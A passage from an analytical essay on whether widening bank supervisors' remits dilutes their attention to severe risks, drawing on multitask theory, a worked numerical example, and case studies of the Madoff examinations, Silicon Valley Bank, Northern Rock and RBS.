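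Here officials put in less effort, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model they move hours from one task to another. They could therefore neglect severe risks without doing more of anything else. Strictly, that would not be dilution, and removing one minor task would help only if it made the agency's purpose clearer. Dewatripont and colleagues also find that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. If this applies to supervisors, then each time Congress adds a mission, it has a reason to allow them less of the discretion their work depends on.

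In *Too Many Things to Do*, law professor Eric Biber (2009) applies the multitask model to American government, treating Congress as the only principal for simplicity. Under this assumption, an agency will tend to neglect a goal if its performance on that goal is hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture or laziness, even if officials share all of Congress's aims, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and so judges them by what it can measure.

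Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which must protect wildlife as well as provide timber, grazing and recreation. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Timber output is easier to measure than the number of rare animals, which are hard even to find. An agency could try to develop better measures of the goals it neglects, but Biber argues that habit and the professional outlook of its staff often prevent this. Bank supervisors face a harder technical problem because they cannot measure risk directly.

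Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes performed worse. The main reason appears to be that the programmes conflict. An agency with many programmes is more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or firms, and its staff are less certain how their work serves the agency's goals.

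This evidence applies only partly to bank supervision. An examiner who checks a bank's solvency and its consumer disclosures is restraining the bank in both cases. The Community Reinvestment Act creates more tension, because examiners must encourage some loans whose safety they also judge. The comparison also doesn't establish which way the cause runs, since Congress may give the most programmes to agencies whose work was already difficult. Carrigan warns that the usual remedies can cause problems too, because an agency that ranks its goals may neglect the lowest ones, and one that separates them may fail to coordinate the parts.

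### A worked example

To see when added tasks do harm, suppose a supervisor has 1,000 hours a year to divide between one severe risk and 15 minor problems. With no work, the expected loss is $200 million from the severe risk and $5 million from each minor problem. Spending h hours on the severe risk reduces its expected loss to 200·e^(−h/400) million dollars, and spending m hours on a minor problem reduces its expected loss to 5·e^(−m/50) million dollars. Each further hour on any one of them prevents slightly less loss than the hour before.

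At first the law requires the supervisor to spend 50 hours on each of five of the fifteen minor problems, and the other ten get no attention. That leaves 750 hours for the severe risk. Then the legislature requires 50 hours on each of the other ten as well, which leaves only 250 hours for the severe risk.

| Situation | Hours on severe risk | Hours on each minor problem | Severe loss | Minor losses | Total loss |
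|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 compulsory tasks | 750 | 50 on five, 0 on ten | 31 | 59 | 90 |
| 15 compulsory tasks | 250 | 50 | 107 | 28 | 135 |
| 15 tasks, hours divided freely | 768 | 15 | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| 15 compulsory tasks, 500 extra hours | 750 | 50 | 31 | 28 | 58 |

(Totals may differ by one because of rounding.)

Adding the ten tasks raises the severe loss by about 76 and saves only about 32 on the new tasks. One more hour on the severe risk would then prevent about seven times as much loss as one more hour on a minor problem, but the supervisor can't move hours because of the minimums. A supervisor free to divide the hours among all 15 tasks would still give about 768 to the severe risk, which would keep the severe loss to about 29. Hiring staff for another 500 hours would also return the severe loss to 31, even with all the minimums in place. In this example, dilution causes severe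 harm only when the budget is fixed and the compulsory minimums are too high. A minimum of 15 hours per task would have added almost no loss, because the supervisor would have chosen about that much anyway.

Some dilution can be worthwhile. With only five tasks and no minimums, the supervisor would put about 863 hours into the severe risk, and the loss from it would be 23. Adding ten tasks raises that loss to 29 but lowers the total loss from 88 to 84. So a drop in the time examiners spend on severe risks does not by itself show that the remit is too wide.

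*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) gives a reason for concentrating attention that doesn't depend on these invented numbers. It models an organisation whose members can either follow a fixed plan or adapt to events, but adapting requires them to communicate. When attention is scarce, the best organisation adapts in only a few tasks and follows the plan for the rest. A supervisor might similarly handle minor duties by routine and keep its experts' time for a few dangers that change quickly.

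But freedom to allocate hours helps only if the supervisor judges the severe risk correctly. Suppose the supervisor in the example believes the worst case would cause a loss of 20, when it would cause a loss of 200. This supervisor would choose to spend only about 167 hours on the severe risk, and the expected loss would be about 132, which is higher than under the compulsory list. Severe risks are easy to underestimate because few examiners have seen one materialise. Agency leaders therefore have a reason to tell their staff what to look at.

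### How priorities become a checklist

Tarullo explains how such instructions can defeat their purpose even when the leaders want rigorous supervision. Leaders cannot watch what examiners do each day, but they see reports from every bank and data on the whole industry. They may notice, for instance, that many banks are rushing into an unfamiliar kind of lending before it has caused trouble at any of them. They may also doubt that all their examiners would spot the danger or act on it. So they declare it a priority, and senior staff set up a process to confirm that each team has examined it.

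The new priority joins those already on the list. In Tarullo's account, leaders can lengthen the list on their own, without a new statute or a wider legal remit. Over time examiners come to treat it as a checklist. It is a reasonably good guide to what their superiors want, and a conscientious employee will work through it.

Following the checklist also protects examiners. An examiner who skips an item to pursue an unlisted worry risks a reprimand, especially if the skipped item later causes trouble. The worry may come to nothing, or superiors may refuse to back formal action on it. If they refuse and the bank learns that the examiner has lost standing within the agency, it may resist or ignore the examiner's later demands. If the bank fails because of something that wasn't on the list, an examiner who kept to the list can at least show that the team followed its instructions.

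A longer list makes this worse, because it can take weeks to gather information on a new product and work out how it might fail, and an examiner with many compulsory items may not have that time. The list works well when leaders already know which kind of danger to look for and only need to learn which banks face it. Tarullo is concerned with dangers that nobody has thought to list, because finding them is the main reason to have supervisors with discretion.

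Examiners do have a reason to look beyond the list. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the agency's inspector general must investigate, and the reports usually put some of the blame on the examiners. When Tarullo raised this with numerous supervisors over the years, they generally answered that any given bank will probably not fail, whereas an examiner who departs from the leaders' priorities suffers for it at once.

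Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, calls this exercise "decidedly unscientific" but revealing. The supervisors were simply those he happened to ask, and they put much of the responsibility for their profession's failures on their superiors. Their answers show that the incentive exists and that some examiners feel it, but not how much of examiners' time it shifts or how often an examiner has dropped a concern about a problem that later caused a bank to fail.

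Tarullo also observes that examiners who disagree with a priority have occasionally applied it half-heartedly, or ignored it, while reporting that they complied. In those cases, the priority takes fewer hours than the agency's records suggest. But even generous staffing may not prevent listed tasks from crowding out new dangers. The Federal Reserve has a special programme for the eight US banking groups whose failure could threaten the global financial system, which brings in experts from across the Federal Reserve and encourages supervisors to raise concerns informally. Even there, some recent participants told Tarullo that "ossification" had set in, and he thinks the programme's complexity may have produced another list that crowds out new dangers.

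A checklist of required tasks takes time from severe risks that are not on it. If a severe risk is on the list, examiners have the same incentive to cover it as any other item, and adding it may be the best way to get a timid examiner to look. An agency's number of priorities is therefore only a rough guide to dilution, and a critic should also ask how much time examiners have left for work that nobody ordered.

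### The Madoff examinations

Bernard Madoff's fraud is a documented case of managers moving examiners from a danger they had not yet explained to a current priority. Madoff told clients that he earned steady returns by trading shares and options, but he did not make the trades and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, failed to discover the fraud before he confessed in December 2008.

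The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never confirmed with an independent party that the trades had taken place.

One of the examinations began in Washington after a hedge fund manager complained in 2003 that Madoff's returns made no sense. The examiners drafted a letter asking an industry body for its own records of the trades, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. According to the inspector general, the reply would have exposed the fraud. In 2004, with important questions still open, managers told the examiners to switch to a review of mutual funds, and they left the Madoff work without writing a final report.

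Mutual funds had become urgent because New York's attorney general had embarrassed the SEC in 2003 by exposing widespread trading abuses in them. This fits Tarullo's account well. Leaders responded to the scandal by setting a new priority, the staff followed it, and a question that belonged to no general programme went unanswered. But this was not scope creep, because the SEC had overseen mutual funds for decades.

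The case is weaker evidence that the new priority caused the failure. The Washington team had decided against sending the letter before its managers moved it to other work, and had concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders instead of on whether he was trading at all. A New York team examined Madoff separately in 2005 and learned of the earlier examination from him. That team had no comparable transfer to other work, but it missed the fraud because it also concentrated on the wrong offence. The inspector general mainly blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a readiness to accept Madoff's answers, and found no evidence that senior officials had interfered to protect him. More hours would have helped only if someone had used them to check the trades, and a single letter might have been enough for that.

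### When added tasks help

The models also allow for tasks that support each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if work on a measured task makes an unmeasured one easier, the principal should reward the measured task more strongly than it otherwise would. For example, a teacher who drills grammar might then find it easier to teach clear writing. Biber likewise expects agencies to do well on goals that make one another easier to achieve.

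Some routine supervisory tasks can help detect serious risks. An examiner who opens a hundred mortgage files to check consumer disclosures can see whether the bank verified the borrowers' incomes. If it did not, the bank may face large losses in a recession. Minor breaches can also reveal bad management. A bank that repeatedly misses deadlines for simple reports may have managers who ignore their staff, and a supervisor would want to know that before a crisis.

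The worked example can include this effect by supposing that each hour spent on a minor problem also does part of an hour's work on the severe risk. If that part is more than about a third, extending the list from five compulsory tasks to 15 reduces the total loss. At a share of about a third, the severe loss still more than doubles, from about 25 to 56, because an hour spent directly on the severe risk reduces it more than an hour of minor work does. The severe loss would rise unless an hour of minor work were as informative about the severe risk as an hour spent directly on it.

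How much an added task helps examiners find a severe risk depends on where that risk lies. Mortgage files contain evidence about mortgage losses, but not about losses on government bonds like those that led depositors to flee Silicon Valley Bank. Evidence of poor management is relevant to more kinds of risk, but an examiner who already knows that managers are careless may learn little from a tenth example.

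The information must also reach someone who can use it. The FDIC's 1971 instruction to file truth-in-lending papers separately made it harder for examiners judging a bank's solvency to learn from them. Agencies that give consumer work to separate specialists may protect their other examiners' time, but the two groups may share less information with each other.

### When supervisors see the danger and hold back

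Pressure to be lenient can also lead supervisors to neglect a severe risk. In January 2006 the federal banking agencies proposed guidance for banks that had lent heavily against commercial property. Banking groups objected, but Tarullo finds the response in Congress more remarkable. Complaints began soon after the proposal, and at a hearing in September members of both parties warned that it would harm economic growth. The final guidance, issued that December, set no ceiling on such lending. Over 500 banks failed in the financial crisis and its aftermath, many after heavy losses on commercial property.

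Dilution does not explain what happened here well. The agencies had found the danger, described it and proposed a response well before the failures. Opponents attacked the work on the severe risk itself, and removing consumer or money-laundering duties from the examiners would not have made that work more popular. In a boom, borrowers want loans and insured depositors have little to fear, so few voters see any benefit from strict supervision. Timothy Long, then chief bank examiner at the OCC, said in 2009 that it was hard to "tell people to stop lending" at such a time.

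Officials can also have their own reasons for delay. Edward Kane, an economist who studied the savings and loan crisis, argued that supervisors put off closing insolvent lenders because a closure would make them look incompetent and hurt their chances of a better job. Tarullo finds this less convincing for banks that are not yet in visible trouble. The supervisors in Kane's account also knew, at least by the later stages, that the lenders were in trouble. Internal records could help distinguish this kind of leniency from dilution. They should show that nobody had time to look at a risk if other tasks crowded it out, and that someone looked and then waited or met resistance if the cause was leniency.

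Leniency can also produce a long list of minor findings. An examiner who expects superiors to reject a warning about a popular kind of lending has good reason to spend the time on paperwork instead, where a finding will cause no trouble. An outsider who saw many trivial findings and few serious ones might conclude that the trivial work had displaced the serious work. Shortening the list would not help, because the examiner would still avoid that kind of lending.

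A 2026 study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, which Tarullo cites, suggests that such pressures matter across the industry. Using confidential supervisory records, they found that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions. The number of duties cannot easily explain this cycle, because Congress tends to add duties after a crisis and seldom removes them in the next boom.

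## Many findings, few on the fatal risks: Silicon Valley Bank

Ten weeks before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. Only seven concerned the two risks that caused its failure. Officials have since used the case to justify narrower supervision. The case is unusually well documented because the Fed published many letters to the bank that it would normally have kept secret.

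### How the bank failed

SVB served technology and life-science companies, many of them start-ups that deposited cash raised from investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's internal review. That review, published in April 2023, is known as the Barr review after Michael Barr, who then led the Fed's supervision. Deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000, and many of SVB's customers kept far more than that in their accounts, so 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, as Tarullo notes.

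The bank put much of this money into long-dated US government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These were almost certain to be repaid, but a bond's price falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. SVB's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so they lost roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose. In 2022 the Fed raised its main rate by three-quarters of a point at four meetings. SVB had meanwhile given up hedges that would have offset some of the loss.

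The rules let SVB leave these losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. A bank whose depositors stay can wait for its bonds to mature and pay in full. At the end of 2022 SVB reported equity of $15 billion, but with its securities at market prices it would have been about minus $3 billion. SVB was also losing deposits, because investment in start-ups had fallen sharply and the companies were spending their cash.

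On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Uninsured depositors now had good reason to get their money out before others did. They withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and that evening the bank told regulators to expect another $100 billion of withdrawals in the morning. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

### What examiners saw and did

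The Fed's Board in Washington delegates day-to-day supervision to regional Reserve Banks, so a team at the San Francisco Fed examined SVB and consulted Board staff on important decisions. From 2017 until late 2022 SVB had the best possible rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. Examiners also rated its management satisfactory in 2021. The same letter contained two basic criticisms of how SVB controlled its lending, and Barr's staff later wrote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* that these and other concerns could have led to a lower rating. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.)

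In autumn 2021 the team examined SVB's plans for a cash shortage, and on 2 November it issued six findings, two of them urgent. SVB responded by improving its stress test, which estimates how much cash a bank would lose in a crisis. The new test showed that SVB's liquid assets would not last 30 days. From July 2022 a Fed rule required SVB to hold enough for 30 days, but the supervisors took no action. Tarullo says they may have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was "operational" and not "real".

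Supervisory pressure compelled SVB to dismiss its chief risk officer in the spring of 2022, according to congressional auditors whom Newell cites. The bank then went seven months without one, which broke another Fed rule. Supervisors consulted Board staff and decided not to cite the violation, because SVB was looking for a replacement.

On 17 August 2022 the examiners wrote that SVB's liquidity buffer was sufficient. They also rated its sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest-rate risk, as satisfactory. In November they issued their only finding on interest-rate risk and lowered the liquidity rating from strong to satisfactory. They gave SVB nearly eight months to correct its models, and the bank failed well before the deadline. Supervisors had also planned to lower the market-risk rating but had not sent the letter when SVB failed.

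When the bank's models produced bad results, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the bank's holdings. Tarullo faults the examiners for not responding quickly and firmly to this, and writes that a "redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine".

### The 31 findings

The Barr review lists the findings that were still open at the end of 2022. Newell groups them by subject as follows.

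| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Information technology and security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and credit risk | 3 |
| Governance, audit and general risk management | 3 |
| Vendor management | 2 |
| Money-laundering rules | 2 |
| Trust and fiduciary business | 1 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| **Total** | **31** |

The total matches the Federal Reserve's own count. Examiners issued the six liquidity findings in November 2021. Of the 12 urgent findings, two concerned liquidity and none concerned interest rates. The list leaves out four open issues about consumer protection.

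These figures are a poor guide to how examiners spent their time, because a finding may take an afternoon to write or follow weeks of work by a whole team. The number of findings also depends on how examiners draft them. They could have combined the six related liquidity findings into two or three.

A list of open findings also overrepresents problems that take a long time to fix. Newell points out that examiners had raised more than half of the 31 before the liquidity findings of November 2021. Replacing a bank's computer systems can take years, and a finding about them stays open until the work is done. The 13 technology findings may therefore reflect slow repairs at SVB more than its examiners' work in 2022.

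The Fed has not published how examiners divided their hours among subjects, and it released only the letters it considered relevant to the failure. The Barr review mentions "substantial supervisory activity" on information technology but treats it as outside its focus. Newell complains that the public has "only the numerator and not the denominator", meaning the work on the fatal risks without the total. The unreleased letters might show that technology took up most of the team's year or very little of it.

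No one has published equivalent lists of supervisory findings for similar banks that survived. If those findings were also mostly about technology, the mix of subjects at SVB would not explain why it failed.

### Too many subjects, or process instead of risk

Critics of SVB's supervision often merge two complaints, though a supervisor could be guilty of either one alone. The first is that examiners covered too many subjects. The second is that they studied the bank's procedures for managing risks when they should have studied the risks themselves.

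The technology findings support the complaint that supervisors cover too many subjects. The liquidity findings are on the right subject, but they mostly concern process. They required SVB to improve its project plan for managing liquidity, set up a way to challenge its own practices, design better crisis scenarios, develop a system of limits, divide its depositors into finer groups and improve its emergency funding plan. None required SVB to hold more cash or rely less on uninsured deposits.

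Newell accepts that the last two of these demands dealt with weaknesses that contributed to the failure. But examiners demanded finer groups of depositors because they objected to SVB's assumption that its depositors would all behave alike, and that assumption proved correct in March 2023.

The finding on interest rates was similar. Supervisors told SVB to compare its models' forecasts with actual results and correct the errors. Newell argues that a perfect model would only have confirmed SVB's own disclosure to investors in the spring of 2022 that rising rates could hurt it badly. According to a speech reported in EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026), supervisors never required SVB to shorten the maturity of its securities or restructure the bonds it planned to hold to maturity.

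The two faults need different remedies. If the law had limited SVB's examiners to liquidity and interest-rate risk, they could still have written the same seven findings. And a supervisor with many subjects to cover could look at the actual danger in each and order the bank to reduce it. Closer scrutiny of procedures can be a kind of scope creep, but cutting subjects from the remit would not stop it.

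Supervisors have to rely on a bank's own systems when it holds many thousands of positions that change by the hour. SVB was much simpler, and a few figures about its bonds and deposits would have revealed the danger. Even so, the work on process was useful there, because the improved stress test exposed a shortage of liquid assets that breached a rule. Supervisors could have acted on that breach but did not.

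### The same criticism in 2009

The Fed had heard the complaint about process long before SVB failed. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed commissioned a report from David Beim and Christopher McCurdy, who completed a draft in August 2009. Newell quotes their advice that supervisors should move "away from studying banks' systems" and develop standard ways to assess risk. They wanted examiners to identify risks independently and spend less effort reviewing banks' controls.

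Beim and McCurdy also criticised supervisors for deferring to banks, especially in profitable years, and for delaying decisions while they sought consensus. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve summarised these criticisms and an internal draft from 2010, which found that supervisors paid too little attention to unlikely but severe events. Both reports influenced how the Fed supervised the largest banks, but it never formally completed either. SVB was too small to be included in the special programme for those banks.

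Newell argues that the emphasis on process survived and that the agencies' manuals encourage it. The Fed's manual for bank holding companies uses each of the words "process", "policy" and "procedure" about 1,600 times, though Newell admits this is a blunt measure. Stronger evidence is that the FDIC told its examiners, two months after SVB failed, that assessing a bank's risk management and audit functions was "an equal, if not more important goal" than assessing its exposures.

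### Why the supervisors held back

Newell and the Barr review agree that SVB's managers were mainly responsible for the bank's failure, but they disagree about what went wrong with its supervision.

Barr's staff put much of the blame on weaker standards. A 2018 law led the Fed to relax its requirements for banks of SVB's size in 2019. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, another chapter of the review, concedes that stricter capital and liquidity requirements might not have saved SVB but argues that they would probably have made it stronger. Newell replies that examiners failed to enforce the liquidity rule that did apply, so they would have ignored additional rules too.

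That reply is less decisive than it sounds. The rule that examiners failed to enforce depended on SVB's own estimate of how much cash it would lose, so managers could argue that the shortfall was not real. The stricter rule for larger banks used standard figures for all of them, and examiners would have found a breach of it harder to excuse.

Barr also argued that the Fed's leaders had pushed supervisors to be less assertive after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Newell objects that much of the review rests on such interviews, without the emails or notes that would let outsiders check them. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the blog bankregblog, called the conclusions on this subject the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". Beim and McCurdy described deference and slow decisions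 in 2009, so the policies of 2018 and 2019 cannot have created these habits, though they may have made them worse.

The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), from the Fed's internal watchdog, paid more attention to how supervisors handled the bank's growth. It concluded that the Fed's approach had not kept up as SVB became larger and more complex. It also criticised examiners for not looking harder at what rising interest rates would do to SVB's bonds. Tarullo highlights its observation that examiners seem to have found the bonds reassuring because the US government backed them. If so, the examiners were thinking about whether the bonds would be repaid and overlooked what they would fetch in a quick sale.

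Tarullo identifies two main supervisory failures in the official reports on SVB and Signature Bank, which failed within days of each other. Supervisors underestimated how serious the risks were and did not follow through on the problems they found. The reports on First Republic also describe slow action. The FDIC supervised Signature and First Republic, so the Fed's particular policies cannot fully explain the pattern. An older review by the Fed's inspector general, covering 35 failures of much smaller banks from 2009 to 2011, also found that many examiners had identified the main dangers but pressed for correction too late.

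According to Barr's staff, supervisors delayed because they felt they needed an "ironclad" case about what had already gone wrong before they could act, and were less willing to judge what might go wrong next. This standard is especially unsuitable for severe risks, because by the time a bank's bond losses have driven away its depositors, the evidence is clear but supervisors can no longer do much about the problem.

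### The new review

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, thought the 2023 review was too hasty and narrow. The Fed commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* states that its aim is to identify shortcomings without assigning blame. Before Starling reported, Bowman said that the Fed was "distracted" and had taken its "eye off the ball", according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

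Distraction plays a smaller part in Starling's findings so far. Bowman presented the first of them in September 2026, as Liezel Once (2026) reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. They describe a long-standing culture of risk aversion in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. It was also unclear who had authority to decide. According to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, this first instalment mainly assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews.

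In a speech in October, Bowman said that officials had known about SVB's interest-rate and liquidity risks for at least nine months before it failed. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports her account of what delayed them. In Starling's assessment, the main causes of the delay were unclear authority and weak accountability. Bowman added that SVB had received 54 findings since 2019 and that none had required it to address its core financial risks. This is fair if she meant that no finding ordered SVB to reduce its exposure, but at least two of the liquidity findings concerned real weaknesses in its funding.

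Starling published a second report on 30 November, after interviews with current and former Fed officials. It concluded that supervisors had been very active but had never dealt effectively with interest-rate risk, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源*. The report attributes this to recurring problems in how the Fed runs supervision, and does not tie them to particular officials or policies.

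In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators question the review's independence because Starling has close ties to Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's supervision when it relaxed the rules in 2019. Bowman voted for those changes as a Fed governor and now says they did not cause the delays. She points out that Quarles stepped down in October 2021, before the worst of SVB's problems appeared. But a leader can continue to influence how staff behave after leaving.

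Other reviewers also had a stake in their conclusions. Barr was blaming his predecessor's policies, and Newell is a fellow of an institute that represents large banks, and those banks would benefit from narrower supervision. Agreement between official reports is weaker evidence than it looks. By Bowman's account, Starling found that two international bodies copied passages from the early American reports almost word for word without checking them.

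Barr's staff, Bowman, Newell and Tarullo all criticise the emphasis on process. Their agreement is significant, especially since Barr's staff had little reason to help the Fed's critics. The staff wrote that supervision was "overly focused on oversight requirements rather than the underlying risks".

### How far the case supports dilution

The evidence on liquidity suggests that dilution was not the problem. Examiners held a separate examination on liquidity, found serious weaknesses 16 months before the bank failed, and later had a test result that showed a breach of the rules. A crowded schedule might have prevented this work, but examiners did it and then failed to act on what they found.

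Dilution more plausibly affected the supervision of interest-rate risk. Newell infers from the letters that the team relied on SVB's models and had no view of its own. With fewer technology problems to pursue, it might have made an independent estimate. But a rough estimate needed little more than the duration of the bonds and the rise in rates, and SVB's public filings already contained a warning. If Starling is right that officials knew of the danger by mid-2022, lack of time is a poor explanation for how they acted in the months that followed.

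Newell thinks the published record strongly suggests that supervisors were "plenty assertive" about the wrong things, which seems to conflict with Starling's description of timid examiners. Both could be right, because timid examiners may still issue many findings that are safe for them to make. An examiner takes little personal risk in telling a bank to improve its password controls, but ordering it to sell bonds at a loss might start the run the examiner fears.

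The list of findings also gives little support to the claim that Congress had burdened SVB's examiners with unrelated duties. Only two of the 31 findings concerned money laundering. Including the four consumer issues would make it six out of 35, but Newell is unsure whether Fed supervisors raised those four. Most of the other findings, probably including many of those about technology, concerned matters that a prudential supervisor would have to consider under almost any remit.

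Newell also suggests that the list distracted SVB's managers. Examiners marked some findings as urgent but otherwise gave little indication of which mattered most. Banks know that supervisors treat old findings as a sign of bad management, so SVB had a reason to work on its oldest technology problems first. A wide remit could plausibly do harm this way even when examiners have enough time, because the firm's attention is limited too. But no published record shows how SVB's managers divided their time, and some of their worst decisions were deliberate, including giving up the hedges and rewriting the models' assumptions.

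SVB is much better evidence that supervisors concentrated on process and hesitated to act than that a wide remit drew their attention away from severe risks. The unpublished letters and records of examiners' hours could still change that judgement, particularly for interest-rate risk. Starling expects to deliver its final report in early 2027, with recommendations and assessments by independent experts to follow.

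## What agency leaders attended to: cases from Britain and Ireland

The Fed published its letters to SVB but not the agendas of its own leaders' meetings. Investigators in Britain and Ireland read the board minutes of the agencies they examined and interviewed the people who ran them, so their reports give a better picture of what senior officials thought important before banks failed.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated most of the financial industry from 2001 until 2013, when separate prudential and conduct regulators replaced it. Parliament made it responsible both for the soundness of large banks and for how tens of thousands of small firms treated their customers. In 2004 and 2005 it also began regulating mortgage sales and general insurance brokers. Its founding statute gave it four objectives: market confidence, public understanding of finance, consumer protection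 and the fight against financial crime. Parliament added financial stability only in 2010.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, borrowed heavily from financial markets instead of relying on savers. When those markets seized up in August 2007, it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. News of this leaked in September and set off the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. In January 2008, MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee held the directors chiefly responsible but concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" (*Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*).

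The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. The FSA classed the bank as a "high impact" firm, and supervisors of such firms were supposed to meet the managers regularly to look for new risks. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that Northern Rock's supervisors held eight of these meetings: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the 2007 part of the review period alone.

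Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told MPs that three of its more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on Northern Rock, although other teams also visited, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*. In February 2006 an FSA panel extended the time between full reviews of the bank from two years to three, which Sants conceded was inadequate. FSA procedures did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so its members could not easily see how far the bank's funding differed from its rivals'.

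Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for Northern Rock. The bank then moved to a team whose only other firm was an insurer, and was grouped with other banks only in February 2007. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, none of the three department heads responsible for Northern Rock met its senior managers. Their division had been busy with the takeover of another mortgage lender, rival bids for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the insurer Standard Life's conversion into a shareholder-owned company, and the new Basel II international capital rules.

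Other work may well have taken the FSA's attention away from Northern Rock, but little of it concerned the treatment of customers, and a purely prudential supervisor would have had most of the same tasks. The FSA's breadth mattered because it allowed the agency to leave Northern Rock with its insurance specialists, which an agency that supervised only banks could not have done.

But other FSA teams had the same remit and did better. In a press release carried by Mondo Visione, the FSA placed Northern Rock at the "extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms its auditors reviewed. The auditors' first criticism was that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about a weakness in its business model. Poor work by a small team, with little oversight from above, explains this failure better than a long list of duties does. The FSA's board added that acceptable supervision might not have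 changed the outcome, which may be true, though the board had an obvious interest in believing it.

### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was far larger, and in October 2008 the government began a rescue that put £45.5 billion of capital into it. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) lists thin capital, reliance on short-term borrowing and the 2007 purchase of much of ABN AMRO among the causes of the collapse. Before bidding, RBS had received "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from ABN AMRO.

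The FSA staff who supervised RBS mostly followed the agency's procedures. The FSA's review team therefore put the main responsibility on the senior managers who had designed those procedures and decided how many staff to assign.

| | Northern Rock | RBS |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent supervisors | 3 | 7 in January 2005, 4.5 in October 2007 |
| Regular meetings with managers in 2005 | 0 | 25 |
| Regular meetings in 2006 | 1 | 25 |
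| Regular meetings in 2007 | 7 (to 9 August) | 33 (full year) |
| Time between full reviews | 3 years from 2006 | 2 years |

RBS's supervisors met the bank 511 times between January 2005 and its failure, counting meetings of every kind, against an average of 472 for its peers. The team had enough contact with the bank, but RBS employed 226,400 people and operated in over 50 countries, and the team could not test much of what the bank told it. One person covered RBS's investment bank, and from February 2007 one person covered Barclays' investment bank as well. When this supervisor left in September 2007, a colleague did the work alongside other duties until April 2008. By June 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS.

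### What reached the board

The review team went through the minutes of the FSA's board from January 2006 to July 2007. Of the 61 major topics discussed, one related in some way to prudential risk in banks. The chief executive's reports contained 110 items, one of which was about this subject. The managing director whose division supervised RBS reported 229 items, of which five concerned prudential risk in banks.

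Even these five had little to do with whether any British bank was safe. Three were about European regulatory initiatives. The other two were about the bids for ABN AMRO, but the directors discussed how the FSA and the Dutch central bank would divide responsibility, not whether the takeover was too risky. In all, seven of the 400 entries touched on prudential risk in banks.

The board's risk committee had similar interests. In November 2005 it looked in detail at six issues:

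- the supervision of small firms
- consumers' financial skills
- firms that treated customers unfairly
- possible mis-selling connected with the state second pension
- the effect of natural disasters on insurers
- the resilience of markets to shocks such as terrorism or bird flu

In October 2006, after the hedge fund Amaranth collapsed, the committee took comfort from the thought that the market was "more resilient now than in the past".

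These counts have limits. The minutes recorded topics and conclusions but not everything the directors said, and some directors remembered informal conversations about risks to banks. The board did not supervise individual firms, and international bodies set most capital standards. The counts cover only the attention of the agency's leaders, not how supervisors divided their time. Still, the skew is so large that a few unrecorded conversations would hardly change it.

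### Where the supervisors' time went

The FSA names two priorities that took up a great deal of supervisors' time. One was Treating Customers Fairly, a programme begun in late 2003 after a series of scandals over the sale of pensions, mortgages and investments. Firms had to produce extensive documents and examples to prove they treated customers fairly at every stage, from product design to after-sales service, and supervisors had to read this material and visit the firms. The programme had two deadlines in 2008, but supervisors had no deadline for forming a view of RBS's funding. The work on Treating Customers Fairly got done, as multitask theory would predict when only one of two tasks has a deadline.

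The review team concluded that the programme "took up a lot of Supervision Team resource and management attention" while prudential risks were growing quickly. This is the clearest official finding of dilution in the British and Irish inquiries. The same supervisors handled both customer treatment and prudential risks, so time spent on one reduced the time available for the other. But the review team did not say how many hours the programme took, or identify any warning about RBS that supervisors missed because of it.

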